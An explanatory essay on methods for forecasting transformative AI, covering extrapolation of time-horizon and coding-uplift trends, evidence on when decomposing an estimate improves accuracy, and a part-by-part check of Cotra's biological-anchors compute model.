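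This explanation also suggests where the fast trend applies. Epoch AI tested several measures for a break in trend and found acceleration in three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both, and a computer can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Someone forecasting an Automated Coder therefore has good reason to use the recent rate. The case for using it to forecast AGI is weaker, because AGI must also do work that nobody can check automatically.

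Part of the speed-up may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the next February, so a trend fitted from 2024 includes this easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since February 2025, which has been above 30 minutes.

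Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to choose a rate. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She wasn't sure whether the recent, faster pace would last, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided that her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

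METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast and far from her second. That doesn't show which forecast was better, because the second was about tasks like the old ones. Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling only every eight months, less than half the speed METR reported, so results from the old and new tasks evidently shouldn't be treated as one trend.

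### Deciding what counts as arrival

Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, so a forecaster has to choose one. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and shows how the forecast date depends on that choice.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.2 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (144 hours) | August 2027 | September 2027 | April 2028 |
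| A working year (1,728 hours) | September 2028 | December 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years (17,280 hours) | September 2029 | February 2030 | April 2032 |

At the recent, faster growth rate, a 120-fold disagreement about the required capability shifts the forecast date by only about two years. At the old rate, when capability doubled every seven months, it shifts the date by about four. People who accept the recent rate can therefore roughly agree on the date while disagreeing widely about the requirement.

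Forecasters sometimes change their estimate of the required horizon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the horizon grows at a constant exponential rate, the first change shortens the wait by about six months and the second shortens what remains by about a quarter. Both changes helped bring his median forecast forward to mid 2028.

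Cotra gives a reason to think the requirement could be quite low. People can't usefully split up a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but they do divide month-long projects, and projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller jobs. If large projects could always be divided this way, AI systems that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this fully works, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, in which case the lower rows of the table would hardly matter.

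### Extending coding uplift instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried a measure with a clearer endpoint, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so the forecasters extended the trend in the gain, uplift − 1. Their model has three parameters: the uplift today, the doubling time of the gain, and the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder.

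Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting multiplier of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the gain (the multiplier minus one), and a multiplier of 20x for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives an Automated Coder in about May 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
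|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 4x | 3.6 months | 20x | June 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |

Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds only three or four months. Today's uplift matters more, and it is harder to measure than a time horizon. The 4x figure for today's uplift is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees. An experiment by METR found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

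The growth rate also comes largely from surveys. Anthropic employees' answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, only the starting point is wrong, but if their exaggeration has grown, the estimated doubling time is also too short.

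Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

This experiment compares one AI model with another, but the AI Futures model needs a comparison with no AI. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.5x on this task, Fable 5 would give 2.7x, and the gain over working without AI would have more than tripled, from 50% to 170%. One well-defined task can't establish a trend, but repeating the experiment with each new model would be much better than asking people how much faster they feel.

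### Exponential or faster growth

Both examples assume steady doubling. In March 2025, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected the S-shaped logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because growth had not visibly slowed. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

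There is a reasonable argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do any task a person can, of any length, would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year in April 2028, five months earlier than with a constant doubling time, and becomes infinite in November 2029. With a constant doubling time, it would have reached about 16 working years by then. A forecaster with only a few noisy early measurements could not tell which of the two curves the horizon was following.

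Growth could also speed up if AI accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on a feedback loop, so a forecaster needs to model the loop as well as extrapolate the trend.

Whether a trend in AI capability looks exponential depends partly on the measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. The same progress can look like a straight line on one scale and an explosion on another. This weakens arguments based only on the shape of a curve. It matters less for predicting a date, provided the trend is regular and the level that would count as transformative AI is on the same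 scale.

### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark saturates when the best systems solve nearly everything in it. METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it introduced in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, so its estimate depended largely on the few that remained. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also start to matter as a benchmark saturates. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

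Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In its January task set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with saturation differently, by combining many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. If a model gets nearly everything right on an old benchmark and 40% on a new one, the new score mostly determines its position on the scale. When models saturate a benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one and link the two through models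 that have scores on both.

The best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch data insight from September 2026. Epoch's newsletter for 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record. But no score on the index means "as good as a person". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. To get a date from the index, a forecaster has to convert its points into something with a meaningful threshold. The AI Futures Project used revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points.

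The index doesn't settle which period to use either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this beyond a chart of scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

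In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew the chart with different sets of models and got different slopes. One version, with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, but there are too few points to rule out a jump plus a moderate acceleration, which gives later dates than a doubling of speed.

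Extending several trends partly protects a forecast against the faults of any one. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extended four measures to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Self-reported uplift gave mid 2028, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. The other two measures, the quality of AI's research judgement and the uplift gained per point on the index, gave dates in 2027. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four measures rely on data from or about the same company.

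### Whether a trend is an outside view

Kokotajlo listed trend extrapolation among the looser uses of "outside view", and the label fits only part of the method. A forecaster can fit a growth rate without a theory of how AI works, and can use other measured trends, such as the falling cost of solar power, as a reference class for whether the rate will last. But choosing the level at which a capability arrives, such as a one-year horizon or a 20x uplift for an Automated Coder, requires a judgement about AI that records of past trends don't make more reliable.

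Extending a trend could also count as a decomposition with one part. Cotra's 2020 model tracks spending, chip prices and algorithms separately, while a time-horizon forecast tracks one number that already reflects all of them. The single trend has fewer inputs to get wrong, and forecasters don't need to know which factor is driving progress. But if companies could no longer afford to keep increasing their spending, the trend would not reflect this until progress had already slowed.

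## When splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate

Decomposition gives a forecaster more numbers to get wrong, so it needs some advantage to offset the extra errors. Researchers have looked for that advantage since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate figures they don't know. Some people guess the figure directly. Others answer several easier questions, and the researchers multiply the answers together. For example, someone with no idea how many car accidents the United States has in a year might still have a rough idea of how many drivers there are and how often a driver has an accident.

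### The almanac experiments

For *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities, with true values from almanacs and fact books. They randomly assigned people to guess a quantity directly or to estimate its parts. They scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. An answer ten times too high or ten times too low has an error ratio of 10.

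Researchers expected splitting an estimate into parts to help when the number is both very large and very uncertain, because people have little feeling for such numbers. Armstrong gave an example from a paper he co-wrote in 1975, which reported that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards praising a brand of chewing gum. The correct figure was 66.5 million, but other papers repeated the wrong one and nobody questioned it.

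| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, guessed directly | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
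| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

*Average error ratios from MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment.*

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. The paper describes the gain on the large ones as about 20-fold, but that number is the median difference between the error ratios with and without splitting. The median ratio fell from about 27 to about 8.5, roughly a threefold improvement. The gains for shoes and trousers and the losses for presidents and bank failures were small enough to be due to chance. The clear results are three large gains (area, accidents and wheat), one modest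 gain (the coin) and one large loss.

The failure was the question about Argentine immigrants, where direct guesses were off by a factor of about five and estimates from parts by a factor of about 47. The answer had only four digits, but one of the parts was the population of the United States, a nine-digit number that the typical participant got wrong by a factor of two. That error explains only some of the lost accuracy. People also disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so splitting replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. The middle half of the direct guesses spanned a factor of ten, compared with almost 140 for the recombined estimates.

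For six of the ten questions, the researchers checked whether the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. They were easier for the coin, the presidents and the wheat, and splitting improved two of those estimates and slightly worsened the third. For the other three questions, where the parts weren't easier, splitting made every estimate worse. Six questions are very few, but the difficulty of the parts explains the results better than size alone does, since it also accounts for *TV Guide*, the one large quantity where splitting failed.

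MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier studies, from 1988 and 1975. From the 1988 study, they picked out six very large quantities on which people disagreed widely. The group that guessed directly was off by a factor of 99.3, and the group that split the estimate into parts was off by a factor of 3.0. On five smaller quantities where people mostly agreed, direct guesses were slightly better, off by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3. In the 1975 study, splitting reduced the error from a factor of 18.0 to 5.7 on three hard problems and from 5.4 to 2.3 on an ordinary one.

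The 1988 figures aren't comparable with those in the table because they measure the error of a group's average estimate. Averaging had already cancelled the differences between individuals, but the direct guesses were still off by a factor of about 100, so nearly everyone must have been wrong in the same direction. Asking a different question reduced this shared error, which asking more people would not have done.

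After studying the earlier data, the researchers changed their cut-off for a "large" quantity from more than seven digits to seven or more. This put the area of the United States, one of the biggest successes, among the large quantities. With the original cut-off, the median error ratio for large quantities would have fallen only from about 20 to 10.

Splitting an estimate into parts mostly prevents enormous errors, which is what a forecaster needs when the plausible answers differ by orders of magnitude. It didn't make people's answers precise. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. People who split the estimate expected 33%, and 9% were.

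### Why the errors add up

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting an estimate to make it more accurate. The whole should be hard to estimate, people should be able to estimate the parts with smaller relative errors than the whole, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly positively correlated. Errors are positively correlated when someone who overestimates one part tends to overestimate the others.

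The conditions follow from the way errors combine. Two parts that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the log error of the whole is the sum of the log errors of its parts. Suppose there are k parts, each with a typical log error (standard deviation) of s, and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) pairs with a covariance of rs², so:

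total log error = s × √(k + k(k − 1)r)

If people are typically off by a factor of two on each part of an estimate, the typical error per part is about 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. When four parts are multiplied together and their errors are independent, the typical error in the result is 0.3 × √4 = 0.60, a factor of four. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, a factor of nearly nine. Splitting the estimate would therefore be more accurate than a direct guess that is typically off by a factor of six only in the first case.

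| Number of parts | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 21 | 63 |

*Typical error factor for the whole when each part is off by a factor of two.*

Splitting an estimate into more parts is worthwhile only if the new parts are much easier to estimate. Going from four parts to eight leaves the total error unchanged if the typical log error per part falls by a factor of 1.4 when errors are independent, or 1.9 when their correlation is 0.5. The formula also assumes that the parts are equally uncertain, which they rarely are. If three parts have a log error of 0.1 and the fourth has one of 1.0, the total log error is 1.01, so better estimates of the three easy parts would barely reduce it.

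Correlated errors can come from a shared source or from a forecaster's general outlook. An optimist about AI might overestimate both future spending and future chips, so a compute model could easily fail the third condition. Errors that tend to offset each other reduce the total error. With four parts and a correlation of −0.2, it falls to 0.38 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.4.

The formula doesn't account for consistent bias, which is worse. If a forecaster estimates each of four parts 25% too low, their product is less than a third of the true value. MacGregor's later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that estimates made by multiplying parts are especially sensitive to correlated errors. It recommends decomposition mainly for very uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or in unfamiliar units.

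### Forecasts built from parts

Some studies test splitting on real forecasts instead of almanac questions, whose answers already exist. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, looked at yearly figures that are subject to opposing forces, such as car accidents, which rise as traffic grows but fall as roads and cars become safer. They split 12 such series, covering accidents, airline revenues, computer sales and cigarette production, and made 800 forecasts for one to ten years ahead.

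The researchers had two conditions for a good split. Knowledge of the subject should show how to separate the opposing forces, and the forecaster should be able to predict each part fairly accurately. Splitting cut the typical percentage error by more than half for the nine series that met these conditions at least partly, and had little effect on the other three. This is better evidence for forecasters than the almanac questions, because the researchers could hold back some early data and forecast it to check beforehand whether the parts were predictable.

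Other studies split a total into pieces that add up, such as sales by region. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) reviews both kinds of split and reports that they reduced error by an average of 35% across nine papers. In the largest study it describes, researchers forecast the total for each of the 15,753 possible pairs of 178 monthly series. Forecasting the two series separately and adding the results was more accurate than forecasting the total directly for 74% of the pairs.

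Splitting an estimate into parts can reduce its percentage error when the parts are added, even if they are no easier to estimate than the whole. If two equal parts each have an independent error of 20%, their sum has an error of only about 14%, because the errors partly cancel. Their product has an error of about 28%. Forecasts of transformative AI mostly multiply their parts, so splitting them helps only if the parts are easier to estimate.

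The same review describes a small study that compared splitting with an outside view. Seven teams of experts estimated software projects by adding up their component tasks, and their errors were 49% smaller than those of teams that estimated the whole directly. But two teams that recalled the details of similar past projects had errors 54% smaller than those of the teams that added up tasks. Two teams are far too few to establish a ranking, but the result suggests that when a close precedent exists, a forecaster should look at it before building a model.

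A model with many parts is usually more complicated, and many studies have examined whether complicated forecasts are less accurate. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The simple method was at least as accurate as the complex one in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

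Green and Armstrong call a forecasting method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand and explain the method, however many variables it has. Decomposition is simple by that definition, so their case for simple methods is weaker evidence against it than it looks. They recommend decomposition, though they prefer sums to products because the errors in a product can multiply. A compute model that a reader can follow on one page would count as simple, but one with dozens of interacting equations probably would not.

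The review also has limits. The two researchers decided which methods counted as simple, and 62 of the 97 comparisons tested ways of extending a time series, often by no more than 18 months. The review's evidence on neural networks comes from systems built before 2015, so it doesn't apply to current machine learning.

### Tests on language models

Language models allow much larger experiments of this kind. Several experiments use Fermi problems, which ask for a quantity that people can only estimate roughly, usually by breaking it into parts. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) tested early language models on a set of these problems. In one case, a model split the question correctly but filled in bad values, and its answer was off by a factor of more than 1,000. In another, the split was meaningless but the answer was nearly right, so a good answer is poor evidence that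 the reasoning behind it was sound.

Small language models make the same kind of shared error as the people in the 1988 study. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to 529 Fermi problems. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. About 90% of the variation in a model's error came from the question, so a model made nearly the same mistake each time it answered the same question. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%.

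Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The study tested averaging, not splitting, but this result is a reason to worry about the third condition. A forecaster who uses one model, or even several, to estimate the parts of a split shouldn't assume that the errors in those estimates are independent.

Other researchers have tested splitting on yes-or-no forecasts, measuring accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts. Asking for a Fermi estimate raised the Brier score by 0.008, and asking the models to break the event into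 parts raised it by 0.007. Asking them to start from a base rate lowered it by 0.011. All three effects are small enough to be chance. Only two prompts clearly changed accuracy, one of which asked for Bayesian reasoning, and both made it worse.

Splitting looks more useful when the model also researches each part. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 forecasting questions, then research and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it had these sub-forecasts. But the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap, and the improvement may have come from the extra research, which was done two days later, rather than from the splitting.

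*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system that divides a question into factors, checks that they don't count the same evidence twice, and combines them as odds. Adding percentage points can give impossible answers. Two ten-point increases take a 90% forecast to 110%, while doubling its odds of 9 to 1 twice gives 36 to 1, or 97%. In a test on 37 events, removing either the check for double counting or the use of odds made the forecasts worse. Building the model before searching for evidence also halved the number of web searches and gave a slightly better score. With so few events, none of these differences is very reliable.

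A forecaster also has to choose the right parts, and language models are bad at this. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would depend on, then compared many forecasts of the same event to see where they disagreed. The predictions matched these disagreements less often than randomly shuffled predictions would have. This held even for basketball games, where the model making the prediction had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts used. If people have the same problem, forecasters may learn which part most affects the result only after building the model and varying each input.

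### How splitting distorts probabilities

Splitting a probability causes a different problem, because the way someone describes an event changes how likely it seems. *Fault trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues, tested this with diagrams that group the possible causes of a failure, such as a car not starting. People barely noticed when a diagram left out whole groups of causes, and they judged a cause more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) confirms that when researchers remove branches, people don't move all of the missing probability to "all other causes", partly because the missing causes don't come to mind.

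Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory from such results. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people assign probability to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description usually raises it. Death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more likely than death from "an accident", though both describe the same event. People's probabilities for two possibilities add up to about 100%, but for three or more they usually add up to more than that.

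*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random error alone could produce this pattern. Suppose people judge a probability by recalling past cases, and misremember 5% of them. An event with a 10% chance then seems to have a 14% chance, because people misremember more misses as hits than hits as misses. An event with a 50% chance still seems to have a 50% chance. If that event has five mutually exclusive causes, each with a 10% chance, the estimates for the parts add up to 70%.

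However, splitting an event into one unlikely case and a remainder can lower its judged probability, according to *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009). AI systems also don't all err in the same direction. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two models about each of three labels separately, where exactly one label was right. One model's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and the other's to 0.71. Such errors are easy to detect, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that a method for reducing them also improved accuracy.

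The bias usually runs the other way when an event requires several steps to happen. In what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists many things that must all happen, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, the result of assuming even odds at each of six stages. Trump won the nomination the next year.

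A single surprise doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but the calculation had a weakness. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at later stages should be higher. If Trump had even odds at the first stage and a 90% chance at each later one after surviving those before it, his overall chance would have been 30%. Forecasters who are reluctant to give high probabilities will also get an estimate that is too low. Six steps with a 95% chance each have a joint chance of 74%, but putting each at 90% lowers the result to 53%. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result.

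People who object to the idea of a multiple-stage fallacy usually point out, correctly, that multiplying the probabilities is valid. Long chains really are less likely than short ones, and someone who dislikes a small answer can call it a fallacy without showing that any of the probabilities is wrong. The accusation is fair only if whoever makes it can point to a step whose probability should be higher given the earlier ones, or to a route that avoids a step. Because of the two biases, an estimate of the chance that AI transforms the world by 2040 will probably be too high if it is built from a list of ways that could happen, and too low if it is built from a list of obstacles.

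### Deciding whether to split

Most of these experiments are only loosely relevant to forecasts of transformative AI. The parts of an almanac question are facts about the present, while the parts of a forecast for 2050 are also forecasts. The splits in the experiments were also true by definition, because the number of drivers times accidents per driver must equal the number of accidents. No such identity links training compute to transformative AI, so a compute model can be wrong even if every input is right. The longest forecasts in the time-series study looked ten years ahead. Armstrong co-wrote that study and most of the experiments and reviews that favour decomposition, so the evidence comes from a small group of people.

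But the arithmetic applies to any forecast, and together with the experiments it supports a practical procedure. The first three steps are adapted from MacGregor and Armstrong.

1. Ask about 20 people for a direct estimate. If the middle half of the answers fall within a factor of ten of each other, keep the direct estimate.
2. If the answers vary more than that, check how large they are. Splitting has the best record when the top quarter of estimates average a million or more.
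3. Ask for estimates of the parts, multiply them, and compare the spread of the results with the spread of the direct estimates. If the direct estimates agree more closely, use those.
4. Look up every part that somebody has already measured.
5. Use different people, data or methods for different parts, so that one person's optimism doesn't affect them all. Then recalculate the total error with a correlation of 0.5, in case they are less independent than they seem.
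6. Vary each part across its plausible range to find the one that moves the answer most. Split that part further only if its pieces are easier to estimate.
7. If the parts are probabilities of alternative routes, include "something else", estimate the whole separately, and check that the parts add up to it. If they are steps, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
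8. Keep the direct estimate and compare it with the recombined one. People who have both tend to settle somewhere in between, but a tenfold gap is a reason to find out which part is responsible before averaging them.

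## Building a forecast from compute, and checking each part against events

Cotra's 2020 report splits the date of transformative AI into parts that people can measure, and six years of data now exist for most of them. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative system. The answer depends on the FLOP that training would take with 2020 algorithms, the FLOP a dollar buys, the amount a developer would spend on one training run, and the speed at which better algorithms shrink the requirement. The forecast date is the first year in which:

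spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP required with 2020 algorithms

The left side is effective compute. Cotra gave the right side a very wide probability distribution, but gave each factor on the left a single path over time.

### The compute requirement

Cotra put the human brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient than evolution's.

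Three of her six biological anchors treat the system as an ordinary neural network of that size:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

The number of examples a network needs depends on how many parameters it has. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. A network running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3×10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, if it kept roughly the proportions of networks in 2020. Cotra extrapolated from the amount of data smaller networks had needed, and her medians imply about 10^14 examples, give or take a factor of three.

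She called the length of an example the effective horizon, which is roughly how long a system must act before it can get feedback on whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word gets that feedback in about a second, while one that learns to run research projects might need a year. METR's time horizon is different because it describes the tasks a finished system can do.

The effective horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, so she split it into short, medium and long ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, 32,000 seconds (about nine hours) and one year. For the medium range, 10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14 gives about 3×10^34 FLOP.

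The other three anchors use biology more directly. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this figure about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes the network has only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted it because it implied that a system able to learn new video games as well as a person would cost about $2 million to train, yet nobody had built one.

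For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP per second, the combined computation of all the animals alive at any moment. She got the second number by assuming 10^21 animals, each with about as much nervous system as a nematode worm.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Year the median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
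| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2035 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2045 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2059 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2071 |
| More than any anchor | none | 10% | Not this century |

*Cotra's anchors and weights. The years come from a simplified calculation with her other inputs, which uses only the medians and an algorithmic gain of 1.3x a year.*

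She began her weighting with the long-horizon network, which she considered a conservative default. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She put most of that probability on anchors that needed less compute, because researchers might find ways to train on shorter examples.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that companies were ignoring an enormous opportunity. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, used 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If slightly larger runs could transform the economy, somebody would probably have tried one. Cotra therefore removed the probability below 10^23 FLOP and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, which eliminated about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

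Nobody can check the compute requirement directly until transformative AI arrives, but progress since 2020 gives some evidence about the horizon. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems mastered tasks lasting seconds without becoming transformative. This seems to confuse the horizon of the tasks a model is trained on with the length of the tasks it can then do. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, and these models can now do some tasks that take people a day or more.

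That looks more like evidence that skills from short examples carry over to long tasks, one of Cotra's reasons for thinking the horizon might be short. She mentioned an OpenAI system that trained with a horizon of about two minutes and beat people at the video game Dota, whose matches last about 20 minutes. But the evidence is mixed, because companies have also added reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

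### The price of compute

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years, or grow 32% a year. Compute prices had been falling more slowly than in earlier decades. She thought it would be a mistake to extrapolate the slow trend for several times longer than the fast one had lasted, and she expected a one-off gain from chips specialised for AI. She considered the forecast unreliable beyond 2040.

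The growth rate has held up well. Epoch AI measured the same 1.32x a year, according to *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*. But her starting level was too low, and she corrected it in 2022. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity rather than the third she had assumed. Together, these corrections multiply to between 6x and 13.5x. Her figure for 2025 rose from about 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar to 3.8×10^18.

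The superforecasters in the XPT, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected prices to halve only every 4.1 years. Their question was about retail prices and left out some of the gains Cotra counted, so the two forecasts are only roughly comparable. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, both forecasts of the price level were already wrong by 2023, and Cotra's 2022 figure was closer.

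### Spending on a training run

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. She assumed that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy, and after that grow with the economy at 3% a year. She worked backwards from what a company might pay for a whole project if it thought transformative AI was within reach, and from the share that would go to the final training run.

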